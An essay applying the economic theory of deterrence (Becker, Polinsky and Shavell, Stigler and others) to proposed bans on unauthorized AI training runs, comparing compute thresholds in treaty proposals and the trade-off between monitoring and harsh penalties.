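# The economics of deterrence for bans on widely owned goods, applied to unauthorized AI training

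## What a ban on unauthorized AI training would have to enforce

Deterrence is the use of threatened punishment to keep people from breaking a rule. Economists who study crime model a would-be offender as comparing the gain from an offense with the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping it. In this model, a government can discourage an offense by catching more offenders or by punishing each one more harshly. Catching more offenders takes police, inspectors and some intrusion into private life, while raising a fine takes only a vote. A ban that relies on a few very harsh punishments therefore looks cheap to enforce, especially when the banned activity needs only equipment that many people already own, because the alternative is to watch all of them.

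Several groups of researchers want governments to forbid the training of the most powerful AI models, or to allow it only with permission, because they fear that such models could escape human control or help people build weapons. An unauthorized training run is one that breaks such a rule. Today the largest runs take place in a fairly small number of conspicuous data centers. Enforcement would become harder if hardware in offices, universities and homes could later produce the same results.

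### Training and how to count it

A current AI model contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Developers first pre-train the model on huge collections of text and other data, then adapt it in further rounds of training, called post-training.

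Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest openly released models fill about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy and move, and nobody yet knows how to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. These are the main reasons the proposals target training. For the same reasons, punishing someone after a training run has finished leaves the model in existence.

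"Compute" is the computing work, or the hardware, that goes into training or running a model. The size of a run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The usual unit for hardware is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia makes for data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs leave chips idle part of the time and partly make up for it with coarser arithmetic. The paper assumes 8-bit numbers and half the theoretical speed, which means a single H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

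### What the proposals would forbid

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has the strictest limits currently proposed. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP of a model that predates the treaty. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

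Some existing models exceed the ceiling on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin.

A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce on its own, so the draft also restricts hardware. Any connected group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters, with location, chip type and serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold of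 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen H100-equivalents equal roughly 48 to 160 consumer graphics cards. The draft also limits each cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which 54 cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed, however slow they were. Few households own anywhere near that many cards.

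Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found four with numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would start with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. *How to not build AGI*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in Keep the Future Human, would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and require reports above 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, would set the same cap and require licenses from 10^25. The last column below applies the speed assumptions of Scher and colleagues to each ceiling.

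| Proposal | Prohibited above | Permission or reporting above | H100s needed to hit the ceiling in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 130 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | about 1,300 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 130,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 130,000 |

The 10^27 and 10^24 limits pose very different enforcement problems. A violator who wanted to finish quickly would need one of the world's larger data centers to break the 10^27 limit, but only roughly a shipping container of equipment to break the 10^24 limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities start to become hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the container would hold far fewer than that.

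### How the limit reaches ordinary hardware

A fixed FLOP limit weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of improvement of a factor of 3 a year, so a model that takes 9 units of compute today would take 3 next year and 1 the year after. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year.

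Scher and colleagues draw the consequence themselves. To keep the same grip on capability, the size of cluster that regulators have to monitor must shrink at the same rate. If the rate is r, the limit after t years is 16 / r^t H100-equivalents. In consumer graphics cards, at MIRI's ratio, that gives:

| Fall in compute needed | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
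| 3 times a year | 48–160 cards | 16–53 | 5–18 | 1–2 |
| 60 times a year | 48–160 cards | 1–3 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

This estimate is crude. It may put the date too early, because it ignores that large models may not fit in one card's memory and assumes that a violator will wait up to two years for a result. It may also put the date too late, because it holds consumer hardware at its present speed. A rate of 60 times a year would be extraordinary if it lasted several years. The estimate also covers only the capability that 10^24 FLOP can produce at the start. If a government worries only about models at the 10^27 level, which take a thousand times as much compute, a card or two would become enough about six years later at the slow rate and less than two years later at the fast one.

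Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Methods for spreading a training run over many small, distant clusters would also loosen the hardware limit, since each cluster could stay under 16 H100-equivalents even if the combined total exceeded it.

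Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research into more efficient training, so that the compute needed to train such a model stops falling. They argue that this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That argument gets weaker as AI systems take over research work, a problem Barnett raises. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have an expert panel lower the FLOP limit at regular intervals, which keeps the rule up to date but brings more and more people under it.

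### What the law punishes now

Existing law puts duties on developers and backs them with fines. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

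Neither law bans training a model, whatever its size, and no law in force anywhere appears to cap training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, a much weaker requirement than a prohibition.

Congress is considering stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of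 Rep. Trahan, 2026). Performing that many operations on 16 H100s would take about 200 years.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to limiting training. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the regulator could order companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs to development, which include compute. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The sponsors have also promised civil penalties, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, does not give an amount. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes similar enforcement in an earlier federal draft, under which the US attorney general, and in some circumstances state attorneys general, could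 seek civil penalties in court.

These measures target companies with revenue and a reputation to lose. A person who trains a forbidden model on a rack of second-hand graphics cards may have neither. Economists call offenders judgment-proof if they have too little wealth to pay the penalty, so a larger one has no more effect on them.

### Watching every machine or punishing a few owners

Let p, the detection probability, be the chance that the authorities discover a violation and punish it. Let F, the penalty, be what the violator then loses, measured in money but including losses such as prison time. The expected penalty is p × F. For example, a 50% chance of losing $2 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million both give an expected penalty of $1 million. Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and F its severity.

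Comprehensive monitoring means continuously checking all the hardware capable of a violation. It pushes p toward 1 and also makes interdiction possible, which means stopping a violation before it is complete. Al Ramiah and colleagues use taxes to explain how interdiction differs from enforcement after the fact. An employer who withholds payroll tax prevents evasion, while an auditor collects back taxes after it has happened. The gap is wider for AI training, because an inspector in a data center can halt a two-year run in its third month, but once the run has ended, the trained model is a file that the owner may already have copied.

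The MIRI draft combines monitoring with punishment. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Below that, the treaty would rely on the prohibition itself, "reasonable efforts" by governments to watch chip sales, and whistleblowers. For forbidden research, which cameras cannot detect, Scher and colleagues turn to punishment. They write that penalties "may need to be severe", cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

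As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, more of the training the treaty is meant to stop would fall below the 16-chip threshold. Governments could lower the threshold in response, registering and checking ever smaller machines until they reached the ones in people's homes. Or they could leave small hardware alone, investigate occasionally, and make F large enough to compensate for a tiny p, as far as constitutional limits on fines allow.

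The appeal of the second course depends partly on how many violations a government can tolerate. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, but a threatened penalty only reduces the number of people who try. Barnett accepts that this kind of monitoring is less useful to a government content with much lower assurance. Such a government might still find a ban worth having if a few people broke it undetected.

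## The economic case for rare detection and harsh penalties

The idea that legislators can calculate the right punishment goes back to the eighteenth century. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Cesare Beccaria held that a punishment works if its harm to the offender exceeds the gain he expects from the crime, counting both the certainty of punishment and the loss of that gain. He called anything harsher "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical", and thought that a mild but certain punishment deterred people better than a terrible one they hoped to escape. Jeremy Bentham turned this into rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that punishment must outweigh the profit of the offense and must grow as it becomes less certain. For habitual offenses that the authorities rarely detect, such as counterfeiting coins, it must also outweigh the profit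 from earlier offenses that went unpunished. Draper (2009) stresses in *Punishment, Proportionality, and the Economic Analysis of Crime* that Bentham wanted the least pain that would work. But according to Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, the early writers did not ask how much effort governments should put into catching offenders.

### Becker's would-be offender

The economist Gary Becker took up that question in the 1960s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he recalls driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the cost of parking in a lot against the size and likelihood of a ticket, then parked illegally on the street and did not get a ticket. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, applies the same reasoning to every kind of offense.

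In the model, a person commits an offense if it offers more expected utility than the best other use of his time and money. Utility, written U, measures how much a person values an outcome. Let Y be the income from the offense, including any satisfaction that is not financial. The authorities catch and punish the offender with probability p, and he then loses F. His expected utility is:

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

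An offender who is caught keeps the gain but also bears the punishment F. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner places on the lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence usually costs a high earner more.

A rise in either p or F makes the offense less attractive. In the simplest case the offender is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average monetary outcome. The offense is then worth Y − pF to him, so p and F affect his choice only through their product.

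### The cost of crime and the cost of fighting it

Becker did not set out to minimize crime. A government could do that by pushing p close to 1 and setting F above the gain, but the police, courts and prisons might cost more than the crimes they prevented. He minimized a total social loss instead:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O

O is the number of offenses. D is the harm they do, minus what the offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with p and O. The last term is the cost of punishment. Courts punish p × O offenses, each punishment costs the offender F, and b converts the offender's loss into a loss for society. A fine only transfers money, so its b is about zero. Prison has a b above 1 because society loses what taxpayers spend on guards and buildings as well as what the prisoner suffers.

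Some readers will object to counting the offender's gain as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell say that leaving it out would raise the best level of penalties and of enforcement effort, but would not affect most of their conclusions. For a training run that might cause a catastrophe, the owner's gain would be tiny compared with D anyway.

### Solving for the best p and F

The government chooses p and F, and offenders respond. Let e_F be the percentage fall in offenses when F rises by 1%, and e_p the percentage fall when p rises by 1%. Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives two conditions:

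D′ + C_O = −bpF × (1 − 1/e_F)

D′ + C_O + C_p/O_p = −bpF × (1 − 1/e_p)

D′ is the net harm of one more offense, and C_O is the extra enforcement cost it brings. C_p is the cost of raising p slightly, and O_p is the resulting change in offenses, which is negative. The left side of each equation is the cost of allowing one more offense, by lowering F in the first equation and p in the second. The right side is the resulting change in the cost of punishment. The extra term C_p/O_p is negative because lowering p saves money on police and courts.

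If all punishment is by fine, b is zero and so is the right side of each equation. Both equations can then hold only if C_p is zero, meaning that catching more people costs nothing. If it costs something, no ordinary solution exists, because the government can reduce the loss from any starting point by lowering p and raising F.

The same result follows without calculus. If the government halves p and doubles F, risk-neutral offenders face the same pF as before, so they commit the same number of offenses and do the same harm. The total cost of punishment also stays the same, even for prison, because half as many people each suffer twice as much. Only C falls. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection, which a government could replace with a $10,000 fine and a 10% chance. The expected fine is $1,000 under both policies, but the second needs fewer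 police. The government can repeat the step until F reaches its upper limit, which in practice may be the offender's wealth. The loss is therefore smallest when p is close to zero and F is as high as possible.

### What attitudes to risk change

Few people are exactly risk-neutral. A 1% rise in p lowers the offender's expected utility by 1% of p × [U(Y) − U(Y − F)]. A 1% rise in F lowers it by about 1% of p × F × U′(Y − F), where U′(Y − F) is the value of one more dollar to someone who has paid the penalty. Each extra dollar lost hurts a risk-averse person more than the one before, so the rise in F has the larger effect. The rise in p has the larger effect on a risk-seeking person, because each extra dollar lost hurts them less than the one before.

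In Becker's model, risk aversion strengthens the case for harsh penalties. If a government halves the probability of detection and doubles the penalty, risk-averse offenders commit fewer offenses, and enforcement costs less.

Polinsky and Shavell disagree, because they count the risk that offenders bear as a loss to society. Suppose an offender has $200,000, including the gain from the offense, and the logarithmic utility function common in economics textbooks. A 50% chance of a $50,000 fine deters him as much as a 10% chance of a fine of about $152,500, but the expected fine drops from $25,000 to about $15,250. The offender is no better off and the public collects less, so the harsher policy is worse if the lost revenue exceeds the savings on police. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people are risk-averse, the best fine is generally below the maximum.

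That argument depends on some people continuing to offend and pay fines. Suppose instead that the law punishes only those who break a standard, that the penalty deters everyone from breaking it, and that courts make no mistakes. Nobody is then punished, so a harsher penalty adds no cost. The cheapest policy is the highest possible penalty with the lowest p that still deters, regardless of people's attitudes to risk. A ban on unauthorized training would be close to this case if it deterred everyone.

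Becker thought that offenders were probably risk-seeking. He cites a common view among people with experience of the courts, that the chance of punishment (p) matters more than its size (F), and early statistical estimates for seven American felonies that agreed. If offenders maximize expected utility, a stronger response to p than to F means that they like risk, at least at the punishments then in force. The Amherst College teaching handout *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment* is more cautious, and suggests that the existing studies may not capture everything relevant about criminal behavior. Experiments are needed to establish whether people really respond more to p.

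If offenders are risk-seeking, the case for extreme penalties weakens, though less for fines than for prison. A government that halves p has to more than double F to keep deterring them. With fines, this is still worthwhile, provided a large enough fine exists. With prison, the total amount of punishment rises, and at some point the extra prison costs cancel the saving on police. The best p and F are then both moderate. Becker's two conditions also imply this when b is above zero, since both can hold only if e_p is greater than e_F.

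Prison may well have this effect even on people who dislike risk in money. Polinsky and Shavell note that the first years of a sentence may be the worst, because of the stigma and brutality, and that people discount distant years. Suppose a potential offender discounts the future at 10% a year. Doubling a sentence from 10 years to 20 then makes it only about 39% worse for him. To keep deterrence constant, the government could cut p by only about 28%, not by half, so the expected time in prison per offense would rise by 44%.

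Becker also corrected Bentham's rule that punishment should grow as it becomes less certain. The rule is right if p is fixed, but when the government can choose both p and F, they often move together, and greater harm from an offense raises the best level of each. Becker found that the more serious of the same seven felonies had higher conviction rates as well as longer sentences. So if offenders are risk-seeking and punishment is costly, the danger of a forbidden training run is a reason to spend more on detection as well as to punish more harshly.

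### Fines first, then prison

Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, worked out how to combine the two punishments. In their model, a person offends if the gain exceeds p × (f + αx), where p is the probability of being punished, f the fine, x the length of the prison term, and α the monetary equivalent, to the offender, of each unit of prison time. If a court imposes a prison term but leaves the offender with some wealth, it could shorten the term slightly and raise the fine just enough to keep the whole sentence equally unpleasant. Deterrence would not change, but society would spend less on prison. The court can repeat this until the fine takes all the offender's wealth, so prison is worth using only for the part of the penalty that the offender cannot pay. The result holds for any attitude to risk.

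Becker had argued for fines on similar grounds. They use few resources and compensate the rest of society for the harm. He accepted that fines fail when the harm exceeds what the offender owns, and thought this explained why courts imprison people for serious felonies.

With the fine at its maximum, the government still has to choose p. Polinsky and Shavell show that it should usually stop short of full deterrence and leave the expected fine a little below the harm. The people whom a slightly higher p would deter gain almost as much from the offense as others lose, so deterring them is not worth the extra enforcement. This result depends on some offenders gaining more than the harm they cause. If nobody does, deterring everyone may be the best policy. People who want a ban on dangerous AI training presumably believe this is true of such training.

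### A training run worth $50,000

Suppose an unauthorized training run is worth $50,000, after costs, to the person who carries it out. If he keeps the gain when caught, he compares $50,000 with the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the probability of being caught and F is the penalty. To deter him, F must be at least $50,000 divided by p.

Beccaria's "privation of the expected advantage" means that the authorities take away the violator's gain when they catch him, so he keeps it only with probability 1 − p. The penalty F then deters him if p × F exceeds gain × (1 − p), so F must exceed gain × (1 − p)/p.

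| Detection probability (p) | F needed if he keeps the gain | F needed if he loses the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $55,556 | $5,556 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.01 | $5,000,000 | $4,950,000 |
| 0.001 | $50,000,000 | $49,950,000 |

The two columns always differ by $50,000, because confiscation acts as an extra fine equal to the gain. That extra fine provides much of the penalty needed to deter violators when detection is likely, but makes almost no difference when the probability of detection is one in a thousand. Which column applies depends largely on whether the authorities reach the violator before he has copied the finished model.

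The penalties are large because each must offset the profit from many runs, most of them unpunished. If p is 0.01, someone who repeatedly trains forbidden models will complete about 100 runs for every time he is punished, and the $5 million penalty equals his profit from all of them. Bentham similarly wanted the punishment of habitual coiners to outweigh their total profit from coining.

Suppose this violator owns $500,000. A fine alone can deter him if p is at least 0.1. At p = 0.01, the fine covers only a tenth of the necessary penalty, so prison has to be as bad for him as losing the other $4.5 million. If he would pay $150,000 to avoid a year in prison, the sentence must be 30 years. Because the fine already takes everything he owns, each further cut in p reduces the expected fine, and the government must make up the difference with more expected prison time. Polinsky and Shavell found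 in 1998 that, for this reason, the longest possible sentence may not be the best one when courts use both punishments, even if offenders are risk-neutral.

### Why the argument appeals when monitoring is dear

If a million people in a country own hardware capable of an unauthorized AI training run, and properly checking each owner's machines costs $1,000 a year, then checking everyone costs $1 billion a year and checking a random 1% costs $10 million. If a check always reveals a violation, a $5 million penalty with 1% of owners checked has the same expected value as a $50,000 penalty with everyone checked. On paper, the government gets the same deterrence and saves $990 million a year.

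The saving is largest for widely owned goods because the cost of monitoring depends on how many people own the hardware, and nearly all of them have no intention of breaking the law. The cost of punishment depends on how many people are convicted, which is a small number if the threat works. Checking only 1% of owners also protects the privacy of the other 99%, which matters to people who object to inspections of private homes.

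Becker thought this kind of saving had tempted governments in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they punished criminals severely but caught few of them. He reasoned that police, judges and juries visibly cost money, while cutting their numbers and making sentences harsher has no "obvious" offsetting cost. This can create constant political pressure to spend little on policing and to punish heavily those who are caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds the same incentive for a private firm that pays for its own detection of cheating. The firm does best with the heaviest punishment it can impose and the least detection that still deters, though harm to people falsely accused can make a milder policy better for society.

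By the same argument, easier detection reduces the need for harsh penalties. Becker expected better police technology to lower the best penalty, F, and suggested that advances such as fingerprinting might explain why punishments had become milder over time. If chips that report their own location and use became cheap and hard to tamper with, there would be less reason for extreme penalties on unauthorized AI training.

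Rare checks deter violations only if potential violators believe the checks will happen. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) starts from the same threshold as the example above, a monitoring probability equal to the gain divided by the penalty. In its model, if the enforcer cannot commit in advance to a monitoring policy, the effect of a higher penalty depends on how the enforcer uses the data it collects. A higher penalty reduces violations under the best policy, but not necessarily under others.

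The chance of detection may also depend on the size of the offense. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies companies that copy a rival's AI model by training their own on its outputs. The chance of detection rises with the amount of text a company takes, and a limited penalty can then deter copying completely, as long as detection is reliable. Larger training runs are probably also easier to detect, since they use more chips, electricity and staff. Small runs on ordinary hardware would then need the most extreme penalties, and the violators in those cases are also likely to have the least money.

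## Why the harshest penalty is seldom the best in theory

Becker's argument for rare, harsh punishment assumes that the government can raise the penalty F as far as it likes and that a higher F does not change the detection probability p. Economists and political scientists have since found reasons to doubt both assumptions, and most of their objections still treat the offender as calculating, as Becker did. The example here is again a violator who gains $50,000 from an unauthorized training run and keeps the gain even if caught.

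### Violators who cannot pay

Suppose this violator owns $200,000. A fine alone then deters him only if p × $200,000 is at least $50,000, so p must be at least 25%.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes the same difficulty for accidents. In its model, a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. Someone with very few assets takes no care, and beyond a certain level of wealth, care increases with wealth. The incentive to take care is stronger if people are liable only when they fall short of a set standard. Meeting the standard removes the liability entirely, whereas extra care under strict liability only makes an accident less likely. A FLOP limit works like such a standard, but the incentive still fails for people who own little enough.

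Prison can raise the penalty above what the violator owns. If he has $200,000 and would pay $150,000 to avoid a year in prison, then losing all his money and serving the year is a penalty equivalent to $350,000.

| Prison term added to the fine | p needed if every year counts equally | p needed if he discounts the future at 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 5.3% | 6.5% |
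| 10 years | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 30 years | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 50 years | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The first ten years of a prison sentence add a great deal of deterrence, but further years add little for somewho discounts the distant future. Even if the sentence were endless, the probability of being caught, p, would have to be 2.9% to deter him, so no prison term is long enough if the authorities catch only one violator in a thousand.

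Differences in wealth also favor more detection. Suppose half the potential violators own $200,000 and half own $5 million. If p is 1% and fines are the only penalty, a $5 million fine deters the rich half, but the others face an expected loss of only $2,000. If the government raises p to 25%, a $200,000 fine deters everyone, and the government has no reason to fine the rich more. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) found that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people.

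The tradeoff between p and F can reverse when offenders are poor. Garoupa (2000), in *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, points out that if the law could fine people only a penny, catching them would be a waste of money. Catching people becomes more worthwhile as the largest collectible fine grows, so the best p rises with F. If the gains from the offense are evenly spread across the population, this continues until the expected fine reaches half the harm. Becker's advice applies only beyond that point, where a higher F lets the government save on detection. A training run that risks a catastrophe does far more expected harm than most individuals could pay for, so a ban enforced by fines would stay in the range where p and F should rise together.

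A defender of harsh penalties can propose holding a richer party liable as well. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who have assets and some control over the offender, as the law already does with employers. For AI training, that could mean the landlord or the company renting out the chips. This works when such a party exists, which is doubtful if the violator trains at home on his own hardware. Shavell also considers requiring people to have a minimum level of assets before they engage in a risky activity. He objects that a $2 million requirement for a chemical plant would exclude owners who could easily afford its expected losses of $100,000. A minimum-asset requirement for graphics cards would exclude most of the people who now own them legally.

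### When a small run costs as much as a large one

George Stigler accepted much of Becker's theory but rejected his reason for limiting punishment, that the offender's gain counts as a benefit to society. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, which first appeared in 1970, Stigler (1974) asked what evidence there is that society values the utility people get from murder or arson. He instead justified the limit by marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit the lesser of two offenses. For example, a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

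A violator might gain $80,000 from a small forbidden run or $100,000 from a large one. If p is 1% and the penalty is $5 million for both, each carries an expected penalty of $50,000. The small run is then worth $30,000 to him and the large one $50,000, so he chooses the large one. If the government reduces the penalty for small runs to $2 million, the small run is worth $60,000 and he prefers it. However, the lower penalty also makes small runs worthwhile for everyone who would gain between $20,000 and $50,000 from one. If a large run does 100 times as much harm as a small one, persuading one violator to scale down offsets the harm from up to 99 extra small runs.

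Stigler noticed another way that low detection rates favor large offenses. If p is the chance of conviction for one offense, the chance of at least one conviction in n offenses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, fifty small training runs carry a 39% risk of at least one conviction, while a single run carries a 1% risk. If the total gain is the same either way, a violator is better off doing one large run.

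A maximum penalty also gives people no reason to stop partway. Someone who has just crossed the FLOP limit and already faces ruin and decades in prison loses nothing more by finishing the run or publishing the model. The government could promise a much lighter sentence to anyone who stops and hands over the parameters, but then the penalty for starting a run is no longer the maximum.

The maximum penalty can still work if p rises with the size of the offense. Stigler expected the state to pursue large crimes more tenaciously. If the authorities catch 1% of small runs and 3% of large ones, a flat $5 million penalty gives expected penalties of $50,000 and $150,000, and the violator in the example goes back to the small run. Such a difference in p is plausible for data centers, but it may be much smaller between one graphics card and ten in a private house.

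### Money spent on hiding

Violators can also spend money to lower p. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that if they do, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set out the mechanism step by step. An offender chooses his spending on avoidance, x, to minimize his total cost:

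C = p(e, x) × F + x

A violator keeps spending on hiding until one more dollar reduces his expected penalty by a dollar. A higher penalty F makes each reduction in p, the probability of being penalized, more valuable to him, so for a given level of enforcement effort e by the authorities, he spends more on hiding.

Suppose p is 10% if he spends nothing on hiding and 5% if he spends $10,000, following the formula p = 10% × 10,000 / (10,000 + x), where x is the number of dollars he spends on hiding.

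| Penalty (F) | Spending on hiding | Resulting p | Expected penalty | Total cost to the violator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $21,600 | 3.2% | $31,600 | $53,200 |
| $10 million | $90,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $190,000 |

The penalty rises 100-fold, but the violator's total cost rises only 19-fold. To deter a run worth $50,000, the government needs a penalty of $900,000 instead of $500,000. For a run worth $150,000, it needs $6.4 million instead of $1.5 million.

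Hiding weakens the effect of a harsher penalty but does not by itself reverse it, since the total cost in the last column keeps rising. Friehe and Miceli prove that a higher penalty can increase crime only if the authorities also cut their enforcement effort in response, which can happen if better hiding makes each hour of police work less productive. They also find that a government that cares only about harm and enforcement costs should still choose the maximum penalty. A lower penalty can be better if the government also counts offenders' gains and their spending on hiding as part of social welfare, or cares about the fairness of the penalty. Few supporters of a ban on dangerous AI training would worry about how much violators spend on hiding.

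Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's analysis and finds that the maximum fine is always efficient if offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. But the same model has some odd implications, such as that a more repressive policy may lead to fewer arrests and more crime.

The government could punish hiding separately, for example by making it a crime to falsify chip records. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, thinks sanctions are a poor way to deter hiding, because an offender who still hides something then has a reason to hide the hiding too. He would rather design investigations and rules of evidence that make concealment harder to keep up, partly by exploiting the instability of agreements to cover for one another.

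Efforts to avoid detection can also make the offense larger. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) model companies that secretly fix prices. A higher fine leads them to spend more on avoiding detection, and because they are then less likely to be caught, they may overcharge customers by more. In the model, this happens only if the authorities run a leniency program, which gives a lighter penalty to a company that confesses.

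Under a ban on AI training, hiding probably does the most harm by making it harder to find a run while it is still in progress, an effect these models leave out. If harsh penalties push violators out of rented data centers and into homes, both p and the chance of finding a run before it ends will fall. This hurts a government that wants to interrupt training more than one that only wants to punish it.

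### Courts that hesitate

A judge or juror who would accept fairly strong evidence for a $1,000 fine may want much stronger evidence before imposing a ruinous penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, built this into the economic model. If courts convict only when they have no reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, and setting every penalty at the maximum may encourage crime.

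Suppose the probability of conviction is p = 10% × (1 − F / $10 million), where F is the penalty. Then p is nearly 10% when the penalty is trivial and zero when it is $10 million.

| Penalty (F) | p | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 9% | $90,000 |
| $3 million | 7% | $210,000 |
| $5 million | 5% | $250,000 |
| $7 million | 3% | $210,000 |
| $9 million | 1% | $90,000 |

The expected penalty is highest when the penalty is set at $5 million. Someone who expects to gain $200,000 from a violation is deterred by any penalty between about $2.8 million and $7.2 million, but not by one of $9 million.

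How much this matters depends on how fast convictions fall as the penalty rises. If a 1% increase in the penalty F reduces the probability of conviction p by less than 1%, the harsher penalty still deters more. In the example, the reduction is 0.1% at a penalty of about $900,000 and reaches 1% at $5 million. We would need real conviction data to know where courts fall on such a curve. Andreoni concludes that fines should increase with the severity of the offense.

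Lawmakers could make violations easier to prove. They could define the offense by a FLOP count, which may be easier to prove than intent, or rely on fines, which regulators can often impose on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction needs. Tamper-proof logs would make the count easier to prove, but an owner who trained in secret will not have kept any. A lower standard of proof would also lead to more innocent people being punished.

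### Risk and mistaken odds

Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, took Polinsky and Shavell's argument about the risk that offenders bear and applied it to acts that nobody should commit, such as tax evasion. If deterring everyone costs too much, some people will still offend and bear that risk. The government can reduce this loss by fining less and catching more people, or eliminate it by spending enough on detection to deter everyone.

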